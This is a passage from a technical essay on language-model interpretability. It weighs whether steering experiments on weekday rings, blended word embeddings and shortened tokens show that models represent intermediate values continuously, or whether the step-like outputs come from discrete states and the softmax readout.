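Unlike the straight line, a fitted curve goes exactly through the points for Tuesday and Wednesday, and at each of those points the answer is almost certain to be that day. Representing the weekdays as seven separate items therefore reproduces both the jump on the straight line, called teleportation, and the orderly progression along the curve. A more revealing comparison would be a path of three straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, which visits the same days without assuming a curve between them.

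If the ring is close to a circle, the two paths nearly coincide for pairs of neighbouring days. These make up 14 of the 42 pairs, so most of the difference in energy presumably comes from pairs that are further apart, where the curved path has the advantage of passing through the days in between.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 target distributions along the curve of outputs between two days, then searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those distributions. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and used no information about the fitted activation curve. It nevertheless bent towards that curve. They scored the match with

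$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances from the found path to the fitted curve}}{\text{squared distances from the found path to its own mean}}$$

For the weekdays the found path scored 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line.

Of the weekday results, this one bears most directly on the arcs. Activations optimized to produce a mixture of Monday and Tuesday ended up near the fitted curve, although nothing in the procedure forced them to be there. The score weakens this evidence a little, for two reasons. It uses the nearest point on the curve, so it ignores speed, as the energy does. It also leaves out directions in which the fitted curve barely extends, so a path could stray in those directions without affecting the score.

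Another difficulty is that the targets come from a spline through seven average answers. A target halfway between Monday and Tuesday is therefore a mixture that the experimenters constructed, and the model may seldom produce it for an ordinary question. The search shows that some activation leads to that mixture, but for an even split between two days, continuity already guarantees that such an activation exists.

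The 0.99 correlation between distances along the two curves doesn't help here, because it involves no steering and, between the days, only compares two splines.

One of their additional experiments, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, bears on whether the arcs represent doubt. They grouped the arithmetic questions by the size of the number to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger numbers made the model's answers less certain, and the groups formed a series of rings arranged in a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering around any of the first three rings still took the output through the days in order, with the probabilities more spread out on each successive ring. In this case, the model's general uncertainty has a separate dimension from the position around the ring. This shows that a model can become less certain without moving onto an arc, though the arcs could still represent doubt between two particular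 neighbours.

### Editing the weekday itself

Gupta and colleagues edited the weekday token in layer 2 of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and read the result at the full stop that ends the sentence. They moved around the ring in equal steps and kept a running total of the Hellinger distance that the output covered. The total rose in steps, nearly flat around each of the seven days and steep on the arcs between them, so the readout is quantised. An output that changed evenly would have produced a straight line. When they edited the ring in layer 28, close to the output, the total rose much more smoothly.

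These steps involve only a small part of the output, because the day names share about 2% of the next-token probability in these sentences. Even if all of that 2% moved from "Monday" to "Tuesday", the Hellinger distance would be only $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$, so the steps may be too small to matter.

Two other findings suggest that it does. They kept the edit in layer 2 and measured how quickly the activation at the full stop changed in each layer from 3 to 31. It changed more slowly near the days than on the arcs, and the difference grew in later layers. So the steps build up inside the network and don't come only from the final softmax, which can turn evenly changing logits into steps by itself.

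They also repeated the experiment on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, where the day names receive most of the probability. Editing the weekday token in layer 2 again gave a staircase, while editing the answer position in layer 28 gave a smooth rise. The smooth result is therefore reproducible, and the staircase is unlikely to be specific to sentences about missed trains. The results also ease their worry that having to choose one of seven words forces a discrete representation, because the same constraint applies at the answer position, where the readout is smooth.

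The repeat also shows at which layers each edit works. Steering the weekday token to a different day produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer position never worked before layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. In between, the model moves the relevant information from the weekday token to the answer position, much as Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B.

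### Why the two edits might disagree

Because of this handover, comparing layer 2 with layer 28 means changing both the layer and the token position. In layer 28, an edit affects the answer only at the answer position, but in layer 2 that position has no ring to steer. A difference between the two results could therefore come from the number of layers that remain after the edit or from what the two tokens represent.

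Gupta and colleagues favour the number of remaining layers as the explanation. With only a few layers left, a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the logits, so moving the activation smoothly also changes the logits smoothly. With 26 or more layers left, the network can suppress small departures from a day and amplify larger ones. They conclude that a smooth response to late steering does not imply a continuous representation. This seems right, and the growth of the steps from layer to layer supports it, since the edit and the position of the reading stayed the same in that measurement.

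A defender of the ring could make a similar objection to testing in layer 2. Each day has one token with one embedding, and the activation has had little chance to change by that layer. During training, the later layers received only these seven starting points at the day tokens, with modest adjustments from context, so they may have learned to recognise each one as a whole. If a model does build a continuous variable out of several words, such as "late on Monday", it might do so in a later layer or at a later token, and a test in layer 2 would miss it.

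Gupta and colleagues accept part of this complaint. They write that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because the concept has a discrete set of values, and they leave concepts such as colour to future work. But the complaint doesn't show that the early-layer ring is continuous. The map of top answers in Mistral 7B also came from editing a weekday token in an early layer. If the arcs there are only a by-product of having seven embeddings, then the ring at that token is seven states in a circle, as Gupta and colleagues say.

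The late ring is harder to judge because in layer 28 the model has nearly finished turning its answer into probabilities. A point between Monday and Tuesday may mean little more than some probability on each day. On this view, Wurgaft and colleagues are right that the arcs of the late ring lead to orderly mixtures of neighbouring days, but their result doesn't show whether the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday before it selects an output word.

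Steering only the answer position, and comparing the layers just after its ring appears with the last few, could separate the effect of depth from that of position. If the steps are sharper when more layers remain, depth matters independently of position. If the response is smooth in all of these layers, the steps are specific to steering at the weekday token.

### Adding in base 10

Steering can change a model's answer without showing how the model computes it. The model could work out "two days after Monday" by starting at Monday on the ring and turning two sevenths of the way round. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round like a clock) do use circles in this way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not do this for weekdays, months or hours.

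They first located where the model does the calculation. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they trained a procedure to find a small subspace of the activation that carries it. They tested each subspace by swapping its contents between prompts. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October. At the last token, swaps of the starting value and of the number to add succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Immediately after that block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the result began to work. Ordinary sums such as "6+8=" showed the same pattern in the same layer.

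They then used the method of Engels and colleagues to look for a circle of answers at that token, but could not find one reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its two inputs.

Swaps between different tasks suggest that the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for all three concepts, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without any edit. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting outputs like 114, over 60% of the swaps from months gave the predicted number, and none gave a month.

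The sums had not yet wrapped round at 12. Sums of 3 and 15 both stand for March, but they produced different numbers after a swap. The model answered "twenty months after October" wrongly, yet 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum of 30. It had added the numbers correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

So the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 into February. The mistakes fit this account. Within one cycle, the model answered 92% of the weekday questions and 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". Adding first and wrapping afterwards involves an extra step that can go wrong on these questions, whereas a rotation would handle them like any others because a ring has no end.

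The calculation uses circles that represent numbers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this research, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on a circle that repeats every 2 numbers, position 2 on one that repeats every 5, and position 7 on one that repeats every 10. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that feed-forward block, adds numbers on these circles for every task. Feucht and colleagues found the circles with probes trained on ordinary sums, then used the same probes to change the model's answers about weekdays and months.

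That steering is weaker evidence than the swaps. It required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size, which suggests the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation. Goodfire likewise calls the account compelling but incomplete.

### What the model needs from the ring

These findings are compatible with the swaps that Engels and colleagues made, although those used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which may calculate differently. The point on the early ring encodes which day the prompt named, and later layers use it, so moving it changes the answer. But if those layers only look up the day's number, any arrangement of seven distinguishable positions would work as well as a circle.

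The ring appears at the answer position once the sum is complete. Steering it in layer 28 changes the day that the model is about to output but does not affect the addition. The late ring can therefore control the output without having taken part in the calculation, which makes the two papers consistent on this point. Feucht and Wurgaft each co-wrote both papers.

The base-10 account also suggests where steps might arise. Suppose an experimenter moves the weekday token's activation halfway from Monday to Tuesday in layer 2. If the model converts that point to the number for one of the two days, the answer will stay constant over most of the arc and switch quickly somewhere in the middle, as Gupta and colleagues observed. If it produces a value halfway between the two numbers, the sum should also be halfway between the sums for the two days, and the steps must arise later. Reading the number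 circles in layer 18 while moving the activation along the arc would show which happens.

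## Blending word embeddings and shortening tokens at the input

Steering inside a network requires choosing a layer and usually fitting a curve. Marro and colleagues (ICLR 2025) avoided both by changing the input. They replaced a word's embedding with a mixture of two embeddings, or made a word count as less than a whole token, without changing the model's weights. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and concluded that the models have learned a continuous form of language, even though they were trained on discrete text.

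### Between apples and bananas

A blend is a point on the straight line between two embeddings:

$$e(w) = (1 - w)\,e_{\text{apples}} + w\,e_{\text{bananas}}$$

Marro and colleagues put the blend in place of the fruit's name and recorded the next-token probabilities as $w$ ran from 0 to 1. The answer to whether the blend was red moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". Llama 3's answer to whether it was a fruit stayed "yes" throughout. Asked for its most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" around the middle, and Gemma 2 partly did so. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

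When asked to repeat the blended word, the models gave noticeable probability only to tokens related to apples or bananas. This rules out the possibility that the midpoint landed on the embedding of a third word, such as "pears", but it leaves open that a model reads the blend as "apples" on one side of the line and "bananas" on the other.

A blend of "cats" and "dogs" gave similar results. The models treated it as an animal throughout, and their answers on whether it meows depended on its position on the line between the two words. Marro and colleagues also blended logical operators, such as AND with OR and AND with XOR, and report "fuzzy" operators whose truth values lie between true and false. They present these results only as plots, and the models often got the ordinary operators wrong, so an intermediate truth value may just reflect unreliable answers for the two unblended operators.

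Their larger test used 50 pairs of objects. For each pair they asked about four properties: one that both objects have, one that neither has, one that only the first has, and one that only the second has. This made 200 questions. The two versions of a question had to contain the same number of tokens, so they could use only 59% of the combinations of question and model. For each usable combination, they took 40 steps along the line, found the steepest change in the probability of an answer, and divided it by the difference between the highest and lowest probability.

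A perfectly even change would score 1. The two example curves in the first section, with logit differences of $4(t - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and $40(t - \tfrac{1}{2})$, would score 1.3 and 10. The models averaged 6.2, with Llama 3 the most gradual at 5.0 and Phi 3 the steepest at 9.3. If the probability follows the same S-shaped curve as in those examples, a score of 6.2 means that it changes from 10% to 90% within about 18% of the line. That is smooth, but much closer to a switch than to an even blend. The average is rough because it gives a small wobble in an otherwise constant answer the same weight as a full switch from "yes" to "no".

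### Where the green fruit comes from

Green is the most interesting of these results because it was not the top answer for either fruit. In about 21% of cases in the larger test, the probability of "yes" or "no" was also at least 0.05 higher or lower at some point on the line than at either end. Marro and colleagues argue that a simple interpolation between the two answers can't explain this.

Interpolating the probabilities can't, but interpolating the logits can. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, works out what happens if a network carries a blend through all its layers perfectly evenly, so that the final logits are a weighted average of the logits for the two words. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the output probabilities for the two words, and $w$ is the weight on word $A$, the softmax then gives

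$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

for each possible output $y$. Multiplying probabilities in this way favours outputs that are fairly likely for both words over outputs that are very likely for only one. The following logits are invented for illustration, but they reflect the fact that some apples and all unripe bananas are green:

| Colour | Logit, apples | Logit, bananas | Probability, apples | Probability, midpoint | Probability, bananas |
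|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0 | 72% | 21% | 1% |
| Green | 3 | 3 | 27% | 58% | 27% |
| Yellow | 0 | 4 | 1% | 21% | 72% |

"Green" is the top answer at the midpoint even though its logit never changes. So a model can answer "green" without representing a green fruit between the other two. If the model did represent one, its answers to other questions about the blend, such as how it tastes, should fit the same fruit. The published questions, about the blend's colour and whether it is a fruit, don't test this.

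The constant "yes" to the fruit question also has a simple explanation if later layers detect fruit by measuring how far an embedding extends in some direction. The embeddings of "apple" and "banana" would both extend far in that direction, and so would any weighted average of them.

### Other blends end up as one word

Backour tested blends in two newer model families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and found sharper borders. One prompt asked for the colour of a blend of three words for things with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, "red" received 99.5% of the probability, whereas a faithful mixture would have given it 50%. Nearly all of 325 different three-way mixtures produced an almost pure colour.

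To find out where the mixture is lost, Backour measured how far the activation $h(w)$ had moved from one word's activation, $h_0$, towards the other's, $h_1$. If $\Delta = h_1 - h_0$ is the whole step between them, the fraction covered is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\Delta \cdot (h(w) - h_0)}{\Delta \cdot \Delta}$$

If a layer preserves the mixture exactly, $\alpha(w) = w$. Backour converted the average deviation from this equality into a score that is 1 for exact preservation and 0 for a hard switch at the midpoint, then applied it to 1,000 two-word blends. In the last layer, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33, while networks with the same architecture but random weights averaged 0.73. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.13, against 0.61 for its random-weight versions. The architecture alone distorts blends a little, and training makes the distortion much worse. This counts against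 the idea that training on text teaches a model to treat blends as distinct values.

Some reasoning methods depend on a model pursuing several lines of reasoning at once from a blended input. In Soft Thinking, for example, the model feeds a blend of likely next words back into itself instead of choosing one. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the model's next prediction after such a blend with its predictions after each of the two likeliest words alone. The prediction after the blend was nearly identical to the prediction after the likeliest word and usually had little in common with the other. When they fixed the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, they could see traces of both words in the first two or three layers, after which the second faded. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) likewise finds that blends collapse in models that have not trained on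 them, and attributes this to a bias from pretraining towards committing to a single token. Given these results, generating several texts in parallel from blended inputs, as Marro and colleagues suggest, would probably require training a model to do it.

An earlier experiment, *Mapping the semantic void II*, asked the model GPT-J to define points on the lines between the embeddings of ten unrelated words. On most lines, the definitions changed abruptly about halfway. From "radio" to "laundry", they concerned broadcasting up to the midpoint, then "a place where people go to buy or sell things", then washing clothes. A few points seemed to combine both words. Between "purple" and "trumpet", GPT-J described a real kind of flower, large and showy, with a trumpet-shaped, purple or red corolla.

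### How a shortened token enters attention

The second way to alter the input is to keep every embedding intact and change how much each token counts. Marro and colleagues call this quantity the token's duration and derive its effect from the attention formula.

Attention gives each available token $s$ a score $b_s$, which measures how relevant it is to the current token. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors $v_s$ that those tokens supply:

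$$y = \frac{\sum_s e^{b_s}\, v_s}{\sum_s e^{b_s}}$$

Now imagine that a sentence is a function of time that holds each embedding for a while before switching to the next. Ordinary text holds every token for one unit. If the durations can vary, integrals over time replace the sums:

$$y = \frac{\int e^{b(u)}\, v(u)\, du}{\int e^{b(u)}\, du}$$

Both $b$ and $v$ are constant while a token lasts. The integral over one token is therefore its usual term multiplied by its duration $\tau_s$:

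$$y = \frac{\sum_s \tau_s\, e^{b_s}\, v_s}{\sum_s \tau_s\, e^{b_s}} = \frac{\sum_s e^{b_s + \log \tau_s}\, v_s}{\sum_s e^{b_s + \log \tau_s}}$$

Shortening a token thus amounts to adding the logarithm of its duration to its attention score. A duration of 1 adds nothing, and a duration of 0.5 subtracts about 0.69. If four copies of "apple" have the same score $b$ and each has a duration of 0.5, their combined weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times e^{b} = 2e^{b}$, the same as two copies of duration 1.

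Engineers use the same term in image models when they merge tokens to save computation. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) describes a method that merges similar image patches into one token and adds the logarithm of the number of patches to the token's score, so that it has the same influence as that many identical tokens would.

Marro and colleagues also adjust the positions, which tell a model how far apart its tokens are. Each token's position is the total duration of the tokens before it, so four copies of "apple" with a duration of 0.5 each span the same distance as two ordinary tokens. Both changes make the four shortened copies resemble two ordinary words, although the model still processes four separate activations.

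### Counting shortened apples

In the main experiment, the task is to count the fruits mentioned in a prompt that contains "apple" four times. As the duration of the four words grows from 0.1 to 1, Llama 3's most probable answer changes from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4. The probability of each answer changes continuously and has a peak.

Marro and colleagues repeated this with 200 counting tasks. For each, they listed every number that was the top answer for at least one duration, then divided the length of the list by the number of repeated words. If a word occurs four times and the list is 1, 2 and 4, the score is 3/4. If duration had no effect, as in what they call the discrete interpretation, the list would have one entry and the score would be 1/4. They then divided the observed score by the discrete one, which gives 3 in this example. The number of repeated words cancels out, so the ratio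 equals the number of different top answers.

This ratio averaged 2.90 over the six models, which gives the figure of 190% more unique predictions. A model gave about three different top answers per task as the words grew longer, instead of one.

The 205% figure comes from a second experiment, in which they shortened the steps of 200 how-to tutorials and asked how many steps each tutorial needed. It includes only numbers from 1 up to the true count, whereas the 190% figure includes any number.

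| Model | Repeated words, any number | Repeated words, expected numbers | Tutorial steps, any number | Tutorial steps, expected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.57 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.60 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 2.54 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 1.95 | 1.34 | 3.46 | 3.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 3.01 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.39 | 2.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.52 | 2.29 |
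| Reported overall | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.28 | 3.05 |

Under the same rule, the increases would be 190% and 228%, or 170% and 205%. The six values in the last column average 2.8, so the overall figure of 3.05 looks a little high unless it is an unequally weighted average of the models. The effect is large either way, but much weaker for repeated words in Gemma 1 and Mistral than in the other models.

The figures show that a token's duration affects the answer, so the model isn't simply counting tokens. But a model that rounded every input to 1, 2, 3 or 4 apples would get the highest possible score. The readout in this experiment is ordered, but the top answer is quantised because the prompt asks for a single digit. The figures don't test the order, since they count distinct answers regardless of the sequence in which they appear.

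Another reason the answers pass through whole numbers is that the input itself passes through four familiar cases. At durations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the four shortened words have the total weight and take up the space of one, two, three and four ordinary words. A model has seen many such lists in training, so only the durations in between are new to it.

An experiment with sums fits this explanation. When Marro and colleagues shortened one of the two two-digit numbers being added, the models tended to treat it as a one-digit number, so the first digit of the answer to 24 + 13 changed from 3 to 2. This happened at some duration in at least 92% of usable cases for five of the models, but in only 29% for Llama 3. The example used Llama 2 because it reads each digit separately, and two shortened digits can resemble one ordinary digit. Llama 3 reads a two-digit number as one token, so shortening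 it can't make two digit tokens resemble one.

It is less clear whether the weight or the position causes the effect. Marro and colleagues also stretched and shrank whole sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and found that this changed the output considerably, which they attribute to duration. But if every token's duration changes by the same factor, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula and cancels out. Only the spacing of the positions can then affect the output, unless some token, such as a marker at the start of the text, kept its original duration. Changing the weights and positions separately in the counting task would show how much each contributes.

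### From sensible answers to a continuous representation

Marro and colleagues infer from these results that models represent language continuously. Their best argument is that the models gave orderly, grammatical and mostly reasonable answers, rather than nonsense, to inputs they had never received, such as half a token or a blend of two fruits' embeddings. This happened in several families of models, with different words and tasks. It would also be odd for an answer to depend on how long a word lasts if training on discrete text had produced a purely discrete system.

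This shows that the computation is robust to unfamiliar inputs, but it is weaker evidence about what the inputs in between represent. As with steering, continuity alone guarantees a gradual change from "yes" to "no", whatever the model has learned about fruit. Marro and colleagues suggest that the continuity in time might simply follow from networks being smooth functions, and call for further research.

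A fluent answer also proves little about the point that produced it. *Mapping the semantic void* elicited definitions for arbitrary points in GPT-J's embedding space, far from any word, and the definitions were grammatical. Its sequel moved from "broccoli" towards the average of all embeddings and found, about halfway, "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family", which is not plausibly a meaning between the two. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the test to fifteen other models and found many of the same outputs.

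*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a more demanding case for continuity, arguing that an in-between state can be a real distinction for a model even if no human language has a word for it. The state is relevant if it occupies a stable region, takes part in later computation, changes the output systematically or responds consistently to intervention. This is a reasonable warning not to dismiss the green fruit just because we have no name for it. But the narrow borders that Backour found suggest that most blends lie within the stable region of one of their component words and don't represent separate values.

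Blended embeddings and half-length tokens also fail Gupta and colleagues' requirement that intermediate states occur naturally. Experiments on the input can't rule out that activations in later layers meet it.

To test whether a model uses a fractional count, a follow-up question could ask how many fruits there would be if the list contained twice as many. Four apples with a duration of 0.6 each have the weight of 2.4 apples. A model that rounds this to 2 before doubling should answer 4, while a model that doubles 2.4 should get 4.8 and answer 5.

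## What step-like outputs do and do not show

When Gupta and colleagues steered the weekday token of Llama-3.1-8B around its ring in layer 2, the output changed in seven steps. Seven separate states could produce these steps, but so could a continuous ring followed by a softmax whose output changes sharply with position. The choice of readout partly determines whether an experiment can distinguish the two.

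### Three readouts

The top token is always a step function of position, so steps in the top token are not evidence about the activation the experimenter edited.

Speech researchers face the same problem. In laboratory tests, listeners hear synthetic sounds that vary gradually from one consonant to another, such as from /da/ to /ta/. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* reports that listeners tell two sounds apart well if they label them differently and poorly if they give them the same label. Yet other experiments show that listeners can detect differences within a category under some conditions, so they retain finer detail than the two labels show.

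The output probabilities are more informative because they vary continuously. However, the softmax that produces them can turn a steady change in the logits into a sudden change in the probabilities.

Measuring a later activation avoids that final softmax. The later activation can still change in steps when the edited one changes continuously, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Attention also contains a softmax, as *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) points out. Steps in a later activation arise before the output stage, but they don't show that the edited layer holds separate states.

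Activations and answers can also differ. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between the activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models. On a purely graded scale, the distance between $x$ and $y$ would follow $|\log x - \log y|$. Adding a constant to this prediction for every pair on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10 made it fit the measured distances better in every model, in all the layers of the main analysis. The rank correlation rose by only 0.02 to 0.09 on average. At the boundary between 99 and 100, it rose by 0.16 to 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models.

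Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi all had the extra gap in their activations, but only Gemma and Qwen could sort the numbers into categories when asked. So a step in a model's activations doesn't always appear in its answers. The activations were also still graded on both sides of the boundary, so a step doesn't rule out graded values next to it.

### Steps from a continuous circle

The smooth function that earlier produced seven wedges of top answers can also produce steps in the probabilities. This is again an illustration, with no data from a real network. For an activation at angle $\theta$ on a perfect circle, with day $k$ at $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, the logit of each day is

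$$z_k = g\cos(\theta - \theta_k)$$

where $g$ is the gain, meaning how strongly the logits respond to position. In a real network, the gain would depend on the radius of the ring and on the weights that convert activations into logits. A softmax over the seven logits gives the probabilities $p_k$. By construction every angle is a legitimate value, and nothing about the circle favours the seven days.

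To find how quickly the output moves as $\theta$ increases, start from $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative is $z_k' - \bar{z}'$, where $z_k'$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to $\theta$ and $\bar{z}' = \sum_j p_j z_j'$ is the average of these derivatives under the output distribution. It follows that

$$\frac{d\sqrt{p_k}}{d\theta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{p_k}\,\left(z_k' - \bar{z}'\right)$$

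Squaring this and adding up over the days gives

$$\left\|\frac{d\sqrt{p}}{d\theta}\right\| = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_k p_k\left(z_k' - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

The speed is half the standard deviation of the logit derivatives under the output distribution. Using the Hellinger distance divides the speed by a further $\sqrt{2}$, but this factor cancels when we compare speeds at two positions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the same variance of the logit derivatives, called the Fisher information, for when the last activation moves.

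With a high gain, nearly all of the probability at Monday's angle is on "Monday". The distribution has almost no spread, so the output barely changes even though the logits are changing. Halfway to Tuesday, the two days share the probability and their logits move in opposite directions, so the spread is large and the output changes quickly.

| Gain | Probability of "Monday" at Monday | Hellinger speed at Monday, per radian | Hellinger speed halfway to Tuesday, per radian | Ratio |
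|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.58 | 1.54 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.18 | 3.07 | 17 |

The circle is the same in every row. With a gain of 2, the output moves at an almost constant speed, so a plot of the distance covered would be nearly straight. With a gain of 20, about 46% of the movement happens in the middle fifth of each arc, and the plot would be a staircase with seven flat steps, as one would expect from seven separate states. For high gains, the ratio grows exponentially, at approximately $0.39\,e^{0.19g}$.

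The table can also serve as a baseline for real experiments. If a model gives its top answer about three quarters of the probability at each day, this simple output stage makes the output change only 1.2 times as fast between days as at them. A much larger ratio would need another explanation. If the top answer gets 99.9%, even a ratio of 17 needs no other explanation.

Raising the temperature means dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 before the final softmax. This makes the softmax less steep without changing any activations, so it is an easy way to test whether that steepness matters.

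Wurgaft and colleagues had to choose a temperature themselves in an experiment on a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. This network outputs images, so they divided the track into short sections and constructed probabilities from the distance between an activation $v$ and the average activation $\mu_b$ for each section:

$$p_b = \frac{e^{-\|v - \mu_b\|/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{-\|v - \mu_c\|/\tau}}$$

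The experimenters chose the steepness of this readout by setting the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5. The car's position is continuous, but a much smaller $\tau$ would have produced a staircase from the same activations, with one step for each section.

### Smooth outputs from a meaningless midpoint

The smooth output in the row for a gain of 2 does not by itself show that there are meaningful values between the days. If we replaced the seven days with seven unrelated words and kept the same logits, the output would still move around the circle at an almost constant speed, although there is nothing between one word and the next.

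This matters most for edits to the last few layers, where the rest of the network is close to a linear map to the logits. As an edit moves from one activation to another, the output will change smoothly through the halfway point, whether or not the model uses that point.

Park and colleagues moved along the straight line between two last-layer activations in a language model, one for a context that calls for "Paris" and one for a context that calls for "Berlin". The probabilities changed smoothly. Near the midpoint, both city names became less likely, and words that fit either context, such as "the" and "called", became more likely. The model didn't produce an intermediate city, and no city lies between Paris and Berlin in any relevant sense. The shared words rose through the same arithmetic that can make "green" the top colour for a blend of apples and bananas.

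They also describe a second path between the same two endpoints. For each activation $\lambda$, they take the average of the tokens' output vectors $\gamma_y$, weighted by probability:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y \mid \lambda)\,\gamma_y$$

A straight line in $\phi$ generally corresponds to a curve in $\lambda$. Along the straight line in $\phi$, the output is a mixture of the two original distributions, and both cities still have substantial probability at the midpoint. Park and colleagues compare the straight line in $\lambda$ to AND, because it favours outputs that fit both contexts, and the straight line in $\phi$ to OR.

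Both paths are smooth, and their midpoints differ because they use different coordinates. So if an experimenter found an even split between "Monday" and "Tuesday" halfway along an arc, it would be hard to tell how much of that result was due to the model and how much to the choice of path.

A midpoint that looks meaningful doesn't prove that the model represents a real intermediate value either. In CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, moving along the straight line from "a black dog" to "a white dog" raised the probability of an image of a black-and-white dog. This happened because the image happens to fit both captions fairly well, which is also why "the" appears between Paris and Berlin.

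The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues obtained by editing layer 28 fit either a continuous ring or seven states with a nearly linear output stage. Comparing them with the staircase from layer 2 on the same arithmetic questions is still useful, because both edits pass through the same final softmax. If the softmax alone made the steps, the layer 28 edit should have produced steps about as strong, provided that the outputs at the seven days were equally peaked.

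### Taking the weekday names out of the output

Removing the weekday names from the readout is a more direct control. Gupta and colleagues did this in three ways, all on Llama-3.1-8B with the edit in layer 2.

The first was their choice of prompts, in which the seven day names receive only 0.021 of the next-token probability, compared with 0.739 for the arithmetic questions. This avoids a forced choice between seven words but does less to rule out the softmax as the cause of the steps. Suppose that in the illustration the seven days hold 2% of the probability at a day and the remaining tokens have fixed logits. At a day, the output then moves at about a seventh of its former speed. The steps are smaller but remain, because the output still moves 2.2 times as fast between days as at them for a gain of 10, and about 9 times as fast for a gain of 20.

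When Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring in real sentences, the logits of the day names and their common abbreviations varied considerably, even though the probabilities of these tokens were tiny.

They next masked the day names as a control. They set the logits of 14 tokens, each day with and without a leading space, to minus infinity before the softmax, which gave these tokens zero probability. Then they measured how much the rest of the distribution changed with each steering step. In the illustration, masking would leave no change, since only the day names respond to position. In Llama, the overall signal shrank substantially, but seven peaks remained.

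The measure here was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. For small steps, it grows with the square of the speed, so a ratio of 2.6 in Hellinger distance would appear as a ratio of about 7. The peaks may therefore look larger than they would on the earlier staircase. The mask also covers only the full names, so abbreviations such as "Mon" and related words such as "weekend" stayed in the distribution and could account for some of the remaining pattern.

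The third control avoids the softmax. Gupta and colleagues recorded the logits of every token in the vocabulary and averaged the size of their changes at each step. This average rose and fell seven times around the ring, in line with the days. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern.

The illustration could not produce a sevenfold pattern in unrelated logits. On a perfect circle with a linear output stage, each logit is a constant plus a sine wave that completes one cycle per lap. The size of its change peaks twice per lap, and the average over many unrelated tokens is nearly flat because their waves peak in different places. The sevenfold pattern must therefore arise before the softmax.

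They also calculated how much of each token's movement repeats seven times per lap. The day names moved the most, but their periodicity was close to the median for the vocabulary, since each name has its main peak near its own day. The seven most periodic tokens were unrelated to weekdays, and each peaked at every day.

Interference doesn't seem to explain this pattern. A token's logit is the inner product of the final activation with that token's unembedding vector, so if a token's vector resembles the one for "Monday", its logit would partly follow the logit for "Monday". But Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors of the most periodic tokens were no more similar to those of the day names than the vectors of random tokens were.

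The fitted path itself could contribute slightly to the step-like outputs. If the ring bends out of its plane, a spline passes through its seven points at uneven speed. In the earlier example of seven separate items forming a ring, equal steps of the coordinate move the activation about 1.3 times as far midway between two days as at a day. Even a linear network would turn this unevenness into a faint sevenfold pattern. Gupta and colleagues correct for it when they measure the speed of later activations, by dividing each change by the size of the edit that caused it, but they report logit changes per steering step, without this correction.

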